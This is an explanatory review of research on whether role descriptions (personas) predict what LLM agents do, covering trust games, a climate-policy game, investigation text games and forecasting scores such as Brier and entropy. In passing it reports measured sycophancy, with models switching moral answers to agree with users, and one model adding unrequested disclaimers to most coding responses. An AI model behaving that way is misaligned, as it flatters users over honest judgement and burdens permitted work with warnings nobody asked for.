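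For the agreeable persona, the researchers measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched to the user's side. For self-regulation, they measured risk-taking in a card game in which a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. More agreeable people tend to conform more, and people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks.

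Han and colleagues then tested how well a model's results predicted whether it had been given the persona. A self-reported agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by about 37 to 81, depending on the prompt style (coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.4 (coefficients of −0.05 to 0.32). For the other persona, the coefficients were 2.2 to 2.9 for self-reported self-regulation and −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking. None of the risk-taking coefficients was statistically significant.

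A personality questionnaire is a poor check on whether a role description will change what an agent does. A list of words for "agreeable" does not include giving up moral judgements under pressure, and models may represent agreeableness differently from how psychologists define it. In its review of earlier work, *Consistent but Biased* (2026) notes that comparisons of single traits find a mismatch between self-reports and behaviour, but that other studies have found that personas change risky choices.

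*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict how their personas will act in the trust game. In this game, the first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The second player receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B played the first player as 50 personas with different ages, education, political views and personality traits.

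Before the games, each model estimated how much money people at each level of a trait would send. These estimates implied an η² for the trait, the share of variance in the amounts sent that it explains, which was compared with the trait's η² in the games. The two differed by 0.54 to 0.56 for openness in all three models, and by 0.40 to 0.49 for conscientiousness. The models generally overestimated the effects of traits when they gave their estimates in dollars. All three correctly ranked the levels of openness by the amount sent, but none correctly ranked the levels of education. The measured effects are rough because there were only 50 personas, but errors of half the total variance are too large to dismiss.

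The models were also hard to correct. When Mannekote and colleagues added a model's own stated beliefs to its prompt, the correlation between believed and actual rankings rose from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller Llama model and from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger, but fell from 0.40 to 0 for Gemma. When they added altered beliefs instead, the models mostly failed to follow them. In six-round games, the models forecast how much a single persona would send, and in most cases their errors grew as the game went on.

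*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) reports the largest effects on choices. Its four agents play a climate-policy game. An industrialist decides whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy cheap or green products. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favour the "tragedy" outcome, in which all four take the environmentally harmful option. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could gain by changing only their own choice. In the other 41, the equilibrium is for all four to take the green option.

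Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether the agents had a persona describing their motives and whether they had a full table of payoffs. They tested four small open models, with five runs of each scenario. In the tragedy scenarios, agents with personas almost never reached the equilibrium, even when they had the table. With the table and no personas, Qwen-32B reached it in 90% of runs and Qwen-7B in 65%. Llama-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it under any condition.

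Removing the personas did not make the agents better players in general. In the green scenarios, Qwen-32B without personas reached the equilibrium in 96.1% of runs when it had to infer the payoffs from the story, but in 16.6% when it was given the payoff table. Mistral's rate fell from 98.0% to 50.2%, and Llama's barely changed. The equilibrium in these scenarios matched what the story suggested, and the table apparently distracted the agents from it.

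These figures exaggerate how much individual agents changed. All four agents had to choose the equilibrium action in the same run, so one activist who campaigns is enough to prevent the tragedy outcome. If each agent independently followed its payoffs 90% of the time, all four would do so in only 66% of runs. The agents without personas were also told to act strategically, so that instruction may account for some of the effect.

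Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven versions of the personas and got an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario. They attribute this variation to the framing rather than to chance. But the statistical test they cite compares the models with one another, so it cannot separate the effect of framing from chance. Some versions also changed how much weight the persona gave to payoffs, so they were more than paraphrases.

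Irrelevant personas tend to have smaller effects on ordinary computer work. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) tested agents with demographic and professional identities that had no bearing on their tasks. It reports that GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by up to 19% under racial personas, but that scores on operating-system and database tasks typically moved by only 2–5%. Shifts that small are a good reason to run the paraphrase control before attributing them to the persona.

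### Expert personas and economic forecasts

A persona may make almost no difference on some tasks. In *Prompting for Policy*, a Bank of Italy study, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o forecast euro-area inflation, core inflation, growth and unemployment for 50 past rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters. Each prompt contained the ECB's latest press release, recent economic data and one of 2,368 descriptions of economic experts. For comparison, they collected 100 forecasts per round using the same prompt without an expert description.

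The average difference in error between forecasts with and without personas was 0.01 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The spread of the forecasts is better evidence of how much the personas mattered, since two quite different forecasts can be equally wrong. For inflation in the current year, the standard deviation among the 2,368 personas was typically 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 among the human experts in the survey. For most variables and horizons, at least half of the personas gave exactly the same number. Some of the remaining spread came from random sampling, because the model ran at a temperature of 1.

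Like the digital twins' answers about their fathers' education, these forecasts were very predictable, but not from the role descriptions.

The selection of personas made this result more likely. Iadisernia and Camassa started with about 370 million descriptions and kept only those that concerned Europe, dealt with monetary policy in some depth and expressed no opinion. Their filter removed, for example, an economist optimistic about American growth. The remaining experts had different specialities but no stated reason to disagree about next year's inflation. A persona convinced that prices were about to surge might well have given a different number. They also point out that removing the personas did reduce accuracy in an earlier replication of the American survey. Those personas described the backgrounds of actual survey participants.

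A persona's expertise can matter more when the questions are closer to its field. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked their 193 prompts, including one with no persona, by accuracy on a broad knowledge test. The two legal personas had an average rank of 4 on the law questions but 75 on the whole test. The prompt with no persona ranked 2nd on law and 1st overall, so even on law the legal personas gave little or no advantage over using none.

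### Why the shares differ

The persona's influence varies mainly because some measures match its description more closely than others. A persona text about careless mistakes almost determines the answer to a question about careless mistakes, and "activist" is close in meaning to the action "campaign". "Agreeable" is much less informative about moral dilemmas, and "monetary economist" gives no information about whether inflation will be 2.1% or 2.3%. The persona also has little effect when the prompt contains strong evidence about the right answer, as the economic data did.

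The choice of personas also matters, because extreme personas produce larger differences. The ADHD experiment included personas ranging from almost no symptoms to severe ones. Its published means and standard deviations allow an estimate for the moderate and high personas alone, in equal numbers. The persona's share falls from 92.3% to about 71% for self-reports, and from 89.5% to about 31% for observer ratings. Those two personas differ mainly in words such as "sometimes" and "often", which is closer to the difference between two plausible descriptions of a purchasing officer. Scores under the moderate persona also varied more from run to run, perhaps because "sometimes" leaves more open than "often" or "rarely".

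Finally, the share of behaviour that the persona accounts for depends on the other factors in the experiment. The following figures are for Qwen-32B in the tragedy scenarios, with its near-zero rates treated as exactly zero. When the agents see the payoff table, the persona accounts for about 82% of the variance in whether they reach the equilibrium. Without the table, it accounts for none, because they never reach it. Across all four conditions, the persona alone accounts for 29%, the table alone for 29%, the interaction between them for 29%, and chance for 13%. The 82% figure is the relevant one for a company that always shows its agents the payoffs, while a company that never does should expect the persona to make no difference to this outcome.

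Changing the story around a task can have a similar effect. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in how agents gathered information as the persona did. But within a single story, the persona's average share reached 64%.

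## Whether a persona carries over from one task to another

A company that is happy with its "cautious" purchasing agent may reuse the persona description for an agent that books travel. A forecaster must then judge how much of the purchasing agent's record applies to the new one. *The Story Shapes the Agent* tests this directly, because its tasks have different stories but call for the same decisions.

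### One investigation, three stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava built three text games. The agent plays a school student investigating a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer with an urgent IT fault, or a detective investigating a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each game has four stages, in which the agent works out the type of problem, narrows it down, traces it and resolves it. In all three games, the agent chooses at each turn whether to read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. It can use each source only once per stage, so it has to be selective.

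The ten personas come from theories of learning styles. One prefers to learn through conversation, another prefers to learn by doing and testing, and a third commits quickly to a conclusion. Each description is about 80 words and is identical in all three games. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B each played every game's seven scenarios three times under each persona, for 1,890 runs in total.

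In all three models, the story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. The persona accounted for more than the story only for the share of moves in Llama's runs, at 25% of the variance against 21%. Both percentages have the same denominator, so random variation between runs does not affect their ratio.

The averages for GPT-4o show how large the effect is:

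| Story | Read | Talk | Test | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 24% | 29% | 6% | 41% |
| IT fault | 58% | 6% | 7% | 29% |
| Theft | 39% | 18% | 19% | 24% |

In all three models, the agents talked most in the disease game, read most in the IT game and tested most in the theft game. Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors, meaning habits that a task's story brings out regardless of the decisions the task requires. They suggest that the habits come from the training text, in which medical stories are full of consultations, IT stories of documentation and crime stories of forensic work.

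The IT game has five characters to talk to and the other two games have seven, but this difference is too small to explain a fall in talking from 29% to 6%. The names of the actions don't explain it either. When the researchers replaced "talk", "read" and the other names with meaningless codes, GPT-4o's share of talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%, and none of the three tendencies weakened.

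The habits also don't look like good strategy. Agents that talked more in the disease game succeeded less often in two of the three models, and so did agents that tested more in the theft game. But agents that read more in the IT game succeeded more often (a correlation of about 0.34). These correlations don't show that talking caused the failures, since an agent that is stuck may talk more.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, and predicted that agents would talk more in it than the average for the first three. The figure was 21%, against an average of 18%. This is a modest success, because they predicted only an above-average figure, and the result fell between those for the disease and theft games.

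Three investigation games are a narrow sample of tasks, but changes of framing can have large effects in other tasks too. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem, and the same option received 4.3% of answers in one version and 68.8% in the other. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, the model Qwen-Plus changed its decision 33% of the time when the prompt mentioned an earlier conflict, although the board was the same.

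A more serious problem for our purposes is that each story also gave the agent a job. The task instructions cast it as a student, an engineer or a detective, and a job is itself a kind of role description. The comparison is therefore between a learning style and a setting plus a job. Some of the "story" effect may come from the job, so the comparison doesn't show that role descriptions in general matter little.

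### Recognising a persona in a different story

Within a single story, the personas had a clear effect on behaviour. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the persona from 16 features of each run, such as the share of each action and how often the agent returned to a location. It was right 31.9% of the time, against 10% by chance. In the IT game, it identified the conversational persona in 90.5% of runs. When trained on one story and tested on another, its accuracy fell to 10.4%.

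The classifier's mistakes suggest why its result was near chance. When trained on the IT game, where hardly any agents talk, it labelled 96.7% of the runs in the disease game as the conversational persona. Almost every agent in the disease game is unusually talkative by the standards of the IT game. The near-chance result therefore reflects both a change in the personas' effects and a shift in all the agents' behaviour. A forecaster who knew the agents' average behaviour in the new game could correct for the shift.

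The Behavioral Consistency Index (BCI) makes this correction. For each persona, story and feature, the researchers calculate

z = (the persona's average − the story's average) / the story's standard deviation.

This gives each persona a profile of 16 numbers in each story, which record how it differs from the other personas there. The index is the average correlation between the profiles from each pair of stories:

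BCI = (r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃) / 3.

A value of 1 means that the persona differs from the others in the same pattern in every story, while a value near 0 means that its profile in one story does not help predict its profile in another. Because correlations don't depend on overall size, a persona with a weak but consistent effect can still score highly.

For GPT-4o, the conversational persona's three correlations were −0.23 (disease and IT), 0.13 (disease and theft) and 0.76 (IT and theft), which average to an index of 0.22. Its average index over the three models was 0.44, the highest of the ten personas. The big-picture persona was the only one with a consistently negative index, averaging −0.13.

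The index varied greatly between models. The confident, decisive persona scored 0.73 with Llama and −0.15 with GPT-OSS. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels, 5% of the indices were above 0.33. At least five personas exceeded 0.33 with Llama, but none did with GPT-4o, so there is little evidence that any of these personas carried over as a whole with GPT-4o.

The classifier's accuracy across stories rose to 21.0% when it was tested on only the five most consistent personas. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the index. However, the conversational persona is one of those five, and a classifier that always chose it would be right in 20% of cases.

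### Words that name an action

Wang and colleagues say that some personas carry over because their descriptions contain behavioural anchors, which are words that correspond to an action the agent can take. For example, "prefers learning through conversation" corresponds to the talk action in every game. Because "high-level thinking" doesn't correspond to any action, the model has to infer what such a thinker would do, and it may infer different actions for an engineer and a detective.

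Their main statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They counted anchors by features rather than words, including each feature on which a persona differed from the story's average by more than 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction in all three stories. This count explained 65% of the variation in the index, but that is nearly circular, because consistent differences are what make the index high.

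Counting action words in the descriptions avoids the circularity, but the count only weakly predicted how recognisable a persona was across stories, and no result was statistically significant. The quick, intuitive persona ranked second for consistency although its description contained none of the listed words. The description of the persona that wants to cover every source contained four, yet that persona ranked ninth, perhaps because those words apply equally to every kind of action.

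A rewriting experiment with GPT-4o is better evidence. The original conversational persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". The new version "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", which is meant to describe the same disposition without naming an action. The researchers ran each version 63 times. The index fell from 0.22 with the original to 0.01 with the new version, and a permutation test gave p = 0.034.

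The 95% figure overstates the effect, since the index was already below the 0.33 threshold before the rewrite. The changes in how much the agents talked are easier to interpret. With the original wording, the agents talked more than the story's average by 0.31, 0.88 and 0.72 standard deviations in the disease, IT and theft games. These differences fell to 0.12, 0.34 and 0.15 with the abstract wording, so the persona still increased talking in every story, but by less than half as much.

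The new version is also full of jargon, so the model may have responded to its obscurity as well as its abstractness. A plain but abstract description, such as "values other people's views", would be a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the persona that covers every source, and its index fell from 0.86 to 0.37. But elsewhere in the paper, the index for the same persona and model is about zero. This second result is hard to rely on without an explanation for the difference.

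### Direct instructions and job roles

The researchers left out job-based personas such as "a cautious analyst" and direct instructions such as "always read before talking" because they expected these to carry over trivially. Companies often write this kind of text, so the main results may understate how well a typical role description carries over. Two of the three models date from 2024, and newer models may follow descriptions more reliably.

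In a supplementary test, GPT-4o was instructed to make at least 60% of its actions one particular type. The share of that type rose in eight of the nine combinations of instruction and story, often by a large amount. The story still influenced behaviour, as the share differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories, compared with 13 to 33 points without the instructions.

The exception was the instruction to test, which had no effect in the theft game. Wang and colleagues say the story had already pushed testing to its limit. Yet less than a fifth of the agents' actions were tests, below the required 60%. Agents could use each source only once per stage, which may have left them with too few tests to run.

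*Consistent but Biased* compares rules and traits in a different setting, a simulated hospital department in which seven agents discuss 20 published cases of spinal cord compression. The evidence for each case stayed the same, and only the prompts for the chair and its deputy changed. Without a persona, the chair decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs. With a persona written as rules of conduct, the rate was 93% for an autocratic chair and 2% for an avoidant one.

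Other versions described only the chair's traits, with no words about treatment or tests. The rates were then 77.5% and 15%, so the traits alone produced 57% and 76% of the effect. A description can evidently change a decision a great deal without naming an action. Some behaviours did depend on the rules, however. The avoidant chair involved the family in the decision in 78% of runs when it was given a rule to do so, but in only 7.5% when it was described as drawn to spreading responsibility.

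Under the rules, the autocratic persona raised the rate of immediate operations in 13 of the 20 cases and lowered it in none, while the avoidant persona lowered it in 17 and raised it in none. The direction of each persona's effect was very predictable from one patient to the next. But all 20 cases pose the same choice, so we cannot tell whether an autocratic chair would be as hasty in approving a budget.

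### From questionnaires to conversations

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, studied a bigger change of task and did include jobs. They gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics. Each model answered questionnaires, wrote an 800-word personal story and a set of Facebook posts, and replied to open questions on topics such as music and family, with and without a follow-up turn. GPT-4o then labelled the free text, for example as happy or sad.

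They measured consistency by the entropy of the labels, a measure of how spread out they are, divided by its maximum:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log(number of possible labels).

The entropy is 0 if every output gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. With two labels, a 90–10 split gives 0.47. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average entropy on the assigned trait was 0.07 for mood, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. Occupations were therefore among the easier personas to maintain, but the labels only show whether a text sounds like an economist's or a nurse's, not whether the agent would make the decisions that person would.

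Personas were most consistent in questionnaires, essays and posts, and least consistent in the conversations, where Reusens and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in consistency between traits they had assigned and traits they had not. This is partly because a model asked about music has little opportunity to express a view on taxes, and the researchers counted neutral replies as inconsistent.

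Unassigned traits can also be consistent because models have defaults. Unless told otherwise, these models usually came across as happy, conscientious, agreeable and open, and they had trouble sustaining antagonistic or careless personas. Other unassigned traits followed stereotypes. In Qwen 2.5 32B, every occupation except the economist came across as extroverted. A forecaster could predict many of these traits even if the role description didn't mention them. Low entropy doesn't prove that a model adopted its persona, since a model told to be careless would get a perfect score if it always sounded conscientious.

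Variation between tasks may not be a defect. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave agents the same personality prompts in four kinds of conversation. When two agents had to agree which artworks to save from a fire, anxious agents reached agreement in 90% of conversations and calm ones in 30%. In a dispute over a refund, the figures were 0% and 10%. The rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests very few conversations per condition, so the difference in the refund dispute may be due to chance.

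Han, Kwon and Gratch point out that people also express the same trait differently in different situations, and argue that the agents were adapting similarly. Whether or not they are right, the adaptation matters to a forecaster only if it is regular enough to anticipate. A rule such as "anxious people give way to a friendly partner but not to a hostile one" would be useful if it held for new tasks, but this experiment is too small to establish one.

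### The model's own habits

The habits of the underlying model may carry over from one task to another better than a persona's effect does. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for such habits in runs that other researchers had already published. They collected 345,667 runs and analysed a balanced sample of 27,803, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that runs the agent's loop).

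A language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or looking something up. From these labels and the agents' word choice, the researchers calculated 318 features. They estimated the average effect of each task and harness on each feature and subtracted it, much as the BCI subtracts the story's average. A feature then had to pass three tests:

- It had to be stable when they split a model's runs on the same task into two random halves (a reliability of at least 0.7).
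- Models that scored high on it in one kind of task had to tend to score high in others (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
- The model had to account for at least 10% of the remaining variance.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 passed all three. The 79 fell into six groups, which the researchers named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. A planful model, for example, states what it will do next at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least.

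For example, the share of activity that an agent devotes to planning had a correlation of 0.52 between tasks, so a model that plans more than others on one task will probably do so on another. But differences between models accounted for only 24% of the variance left after the adjustment, and the other 76% was between runs of the same model. Knowing the model would therefore improve a forecast of planning on a new task, but it would leave most of the variation between single runs unexplained.

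The labels are also rough. On 56 steps that both a person and the model labelled, their agreement was 0.30, and 0.22 for planning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random errors would tend to hide real habits, but errors that depend on a model's writing style could make it look as if a model has habits it doesn't have. The features based on word choice do not have this problem. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) also provides independent evidence that models act in recognisable ways. It identified which of 14 models was operating a web browser from the model's actions on the page, scoring up to 96% on a standard measure of classification accuracy.

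Habits can change from one version of a model to the next. GPT-5.1 was 2.65 standard deviations less planful than the average model, while GPT-5.5 was 0.71 standard deviations more planful. Asking a model about itself can't replace new measurements, since Zhao and colleagues found almost no relation between the six groups of habits and the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. The correlation between extraversion and energetic behaviour, which ought to match, was 0.07.

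### Adding the role to the habits

Zhao and colleagues did not vary the personas, so their results cannot show what a role description adds to a model's habits. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this for individual decisions. They stopped 40 short stories and scripts partway through and had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continue them by playing the characters. At each of 3,846 decisions, they also removed the character's persona, kept everything else the same, and recorded what the model did without it.

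A judge model rated how forcefully each character acted on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line (for example, by threats or theft). It also judged which one or two steps fit the persona. In about three-quarters of decisions, the tested model already acted within that range without the persona. Adding the persona moved the action to a different step that fit the persona in only 7% of decisions for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 16–18% for the other five models.

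According to the published shares, the actions with and without the persona were on the same step at 74–87% of decisions, depending on the model. Running the model without the persona from the same point in the story would therefore usually have predicted how forcefully the character acted. But a forecaster could also have done fairly well by always predicting the middle step, "press", because the personas called for it at 53% of decisions.

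For the new travel agent, this suggests starting with how the model handles travel bookings without the persona, then shifting the forecast towards caution. The shift can be larger if the description includes an action the agent can take, such as asking for approval, and if the model takes on personas readily, which some models do more than others. In the simulated social network described earlier, Roytburg and Ippolito could identify the persona from a single text 50.8% of the time when Gemma wrote it, compared with 32.6% across all five models.

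The stories also show that a forecaster should trust a persona less when it calls for crossing a line. In those cases, the character took a milder action at 20% of decisions, compared with 3% when the persona called for pressing. One character's persona placed her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this in every interview during the story. Yet when the situation called for force, she chose a more cautious course, as did the model without her persona. Across all characters, Zhang and colleagues found that how well a character expressed its traits in interviews did not predict how much its persona changed its choices.

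## Random sampling and the best forecast it allows

Even someone who knew the cautious purchasing agent's approval rate exactly could not tell whether it would approve the next order, because the software draws each token at random. This randomness limits how accurate any forecast can be, and the limit is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no choice.

### Temperature

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The software turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the formula

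P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent whose next token is one of four actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for details | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
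| 2 | 45% | 26% | 21% | 8% |

To draw a token, the software gives each token a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, generates a number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. The same number with the same probabilities always gives the same token. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to pick the token with the highest score.

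With only two options, the odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose the purchasing agent's decision depended on a single token, and its approval rates of 70% ("cautious") and 90% ("bold") were for temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the rates would be 84% and 99%, and at 2 they would be 60% and 75%. At zero, the agent would approve every time with either persona. A persona's effect measured at one temperature may therefore not hold at another.

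Real agents usually write some reasoning before they act, and the temperature affects every token of it. In that case, the formula can't convert an approval rate from one temperature to another, so the builder has to measure the rate at the temperature the agent will use.

### Entropy

Entropy, used earlier to measure how spread out labels are, also measures how uncertain an outcome is before the draw. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and without dividing by the maximum, it is

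H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

in bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. For four actions, the maximum is 2 bits. The support agent's next token has an entropy of 0.69 bits at a temperature of 0.5, 1.39 bits at 1 and 1.78 bits at 2.

A yes-or-no choice has an entropy of 1 bit when the probability of yes is 50%, 0.88 bits at 70% and 0.47 bits at 90%. Entropy falls slowly at first as the odds become uneven, so an agent that approves 70% of orders is almost as hard to predict as a coin toss.

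Some model providers report the probabilities of the top few tokens, which lets a forecaster estimate the entropy from a single call. But Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) warn in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that providers typically report the probabilities for a temperature of 1, even when they sample at a different temperature. If the reported probability of one of two options is 70% and the agent runs at a temperature of 0.5, the forecaster should expect the agent to choose that option 84% of the time.

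### The best possible scores

Suppose an agent approves an order with probability *p*, and the forecaster knows *p*.

A forecaster who must name one outcome does best by always naming the more likely one. That forecast is right in a fraction max(*p*, 1 − *p*) of runs, which is 70% for the cautious agent. Guessing "approve" in a random 70% of runs, to match the agent's rate, would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

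If the forecaster states a probability *f* instead, we can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between *f* and the outcome, coded 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Lower is better. The outcome is 1 with probability *p*, so the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero when *f* = *p*. The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*).

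The log score is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its expected value is

−p log₂ f − (1 − p) log₂(1 − f).

This is lowest where *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which again means *f* = *p*. Substituting *p* for *f* gives the formula for entropy, so the best expected log score is the entropy of the choice.

| Approval rate | Best hit rate | Best Brier score | Best log score (bits) |
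|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The best expected Brier score for the cautious agent is 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Forecasting approval with certainty would give an expected score of 0.30, and the first refusal would make the log score infinite.

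### What knowing the persona is worth

Now suppose that half the company's purchasing agents are "cautious" and approve the order 70% of the time, while the other half are "bold" and approve it 90% of the time. If the forecaster can't tell which kind of agent has received the order, the best forecast is the overall approval rate of 80%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who knows the persona forecasts 70% or 90% and expects a score of 0.21 or 0.09, which averages 0.15.

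The persona moves the approval rate by 20 percentage points but improves the Brier score by only 0.01. It doesn't improve the hit rate, because "approve" is the best guess for both agents. The 0.01 improvement equals the variance between the two personas, which is about 6% of the total variance of 0.16, as calculated earlier.

Conditional entropy expresses the same comparison in bits. It is the average uncertainty that remains once the forecaster knows the persona:

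H(choice | persona) = 0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.469 = 0.675 bits.

Without the persona, the entropy is 0.722 bits. Knowing the persona reduces it to 0.675 bits, a drop of 0.047 bits, or less than 7%.

Other facts can improve a forecast much more than the persona does. In the example, the agents approve the second order, which comes from an unknown supplier, in 10% of runs as "cautious" and 30% as "bold". If the two orders are equally common and the forecaster knows neither the order nor the persona, the approval rate is 50% and the best Brier score is 0.25. Knowing the order reduces the score to 0.16, and knowing the persona as well reduces it to 0.15. The order provides 0.278 bits of information about the decision, and the persona then adds 0.047 bits.

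Knowing which language model has the persona can improve the forecast even more. In the programming study with the librarian persona, Claude Opus 4.8 added a disclaimer to 55 of 60 responses and GPT-5.5 to none of 59. If both models were equally common and these rates were exact, knowing the model would provide 0.79 bits of information about whether a response would include a disclaimer and reduce the best Brier score from 0.25 to 0.04.

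How much the persona helps also depends on what the forecaster has to predict. For the share of approvals in 100 runs by a single agent, the best forecast without the persona is 80%, which typically misses by about 11 percentage points because the true rate is always 10 points away. With the persona, the typical miss is about 4 points. The persona reduces the mean squared error by 87%, compared with 6% for a single run. A persona that hardly helps predict one decision can therefore be very useful for planning a month's budget.

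If two equally common personas have approval rates 20 points apart, knowing the persona always improves the Brier score by 0.01. The improvement in the log score, measured in bits, is larger when the rates are near 0% or 100%. It is 0.089 bits for rates of 1% and 21%, almost twice as much as for 70% and 90%. The log score therefore better reflects the value of knowing a persona that makes a rare action more common.

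### Uncertainty about words and about decisions

All these figures concern the decision to approve or decline, and the entropy of the agent's exact words is much higher. Because the words determine the decision, the two are related by

H(words) = H(decision) + H(words | decision).

Suppose the cautious agent can phrase each decision in eight equally likely ways. The entropy of its words is then 0.88 + 3 = 3.88 bits. If the builder required a fixed phrase for each decision, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, but the decision would be no easier to predict.

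*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) separates three sources of uncertainty: how someone words the prompt, which tokens the model generates, and how a reader interprets them. Herbold and Lemmerich argue that anyone measuring uncertainty should specify which of these vary and which outputs count as the same. For the purchasing agent, outputs again count as the same if they lead to the same action.

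The measured uncertainty also depends on where in the output the forecaster measures it. If the agent writes that the price is over budget and then writes "decline", the last word may have a probability close to 1, even though the decision was uncertain until the agent wrote the reason. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, therefore switched off the models' reasoning before reading the answer's probabilities.

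### Why a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs

A builder who wants an agent to behave the same way every time may set its temperature to zero. This removes the random draw, but rounding still makes the scores depend slightly on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. Rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

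Thinking Machines found that results for the same request vary mainly because the software processes it alongside other users' requests, and that set changes with traffic. For any one user, the changes are effectively random. Programmers often blame the many processors in a graphics chip, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but typical model software gives identical results whenever it processes an identical set of requests.

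In the test with 1,000 identical requests described earlier, the texts first differed on the birthplace of the physicist Richard Feynman, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

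Such changes happen when the top two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, compared with only 4% of positions overall. In a further comparison of number formats, the coarsest produced 320 changes and the finest produced none, but the finest needs about twice as much memory and computation.

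At a rate of 0.19% per token, a text of 1,000 tokens would have an 85% chance of containing at least one change if the changes were independent. Most would probably be harmless, as in the Feynman example, where both versions are correct. But a change can directly alter an agent's decision if its two best options are nearly tied, and a change in the earlier reasoning can also affect the decision.

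Rounding affects agents at higher temperatures as well. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities in four open models and found that those between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted significantly with the other requests in the batch, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. These shifts make little difference to a forecaster. If the other requests move the approval probability between 68% and 72%, around an average of 70%, a forecaster who can't see those requests should still forecast 70% and expect a Brier score of 0.21.

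Outputs can also change for reasons unrelated to rounding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling users. Hydari and Iqbal note that no model setting can keep a web page or a live database from changing between runs.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that a model's answers often hardly vary, even at a temperature of 1, where we might expect them to vary a lot. They were testing an assumption behind simulated surveys, that each call to a model gives a fresh draw from the answers that people like the persona would give.

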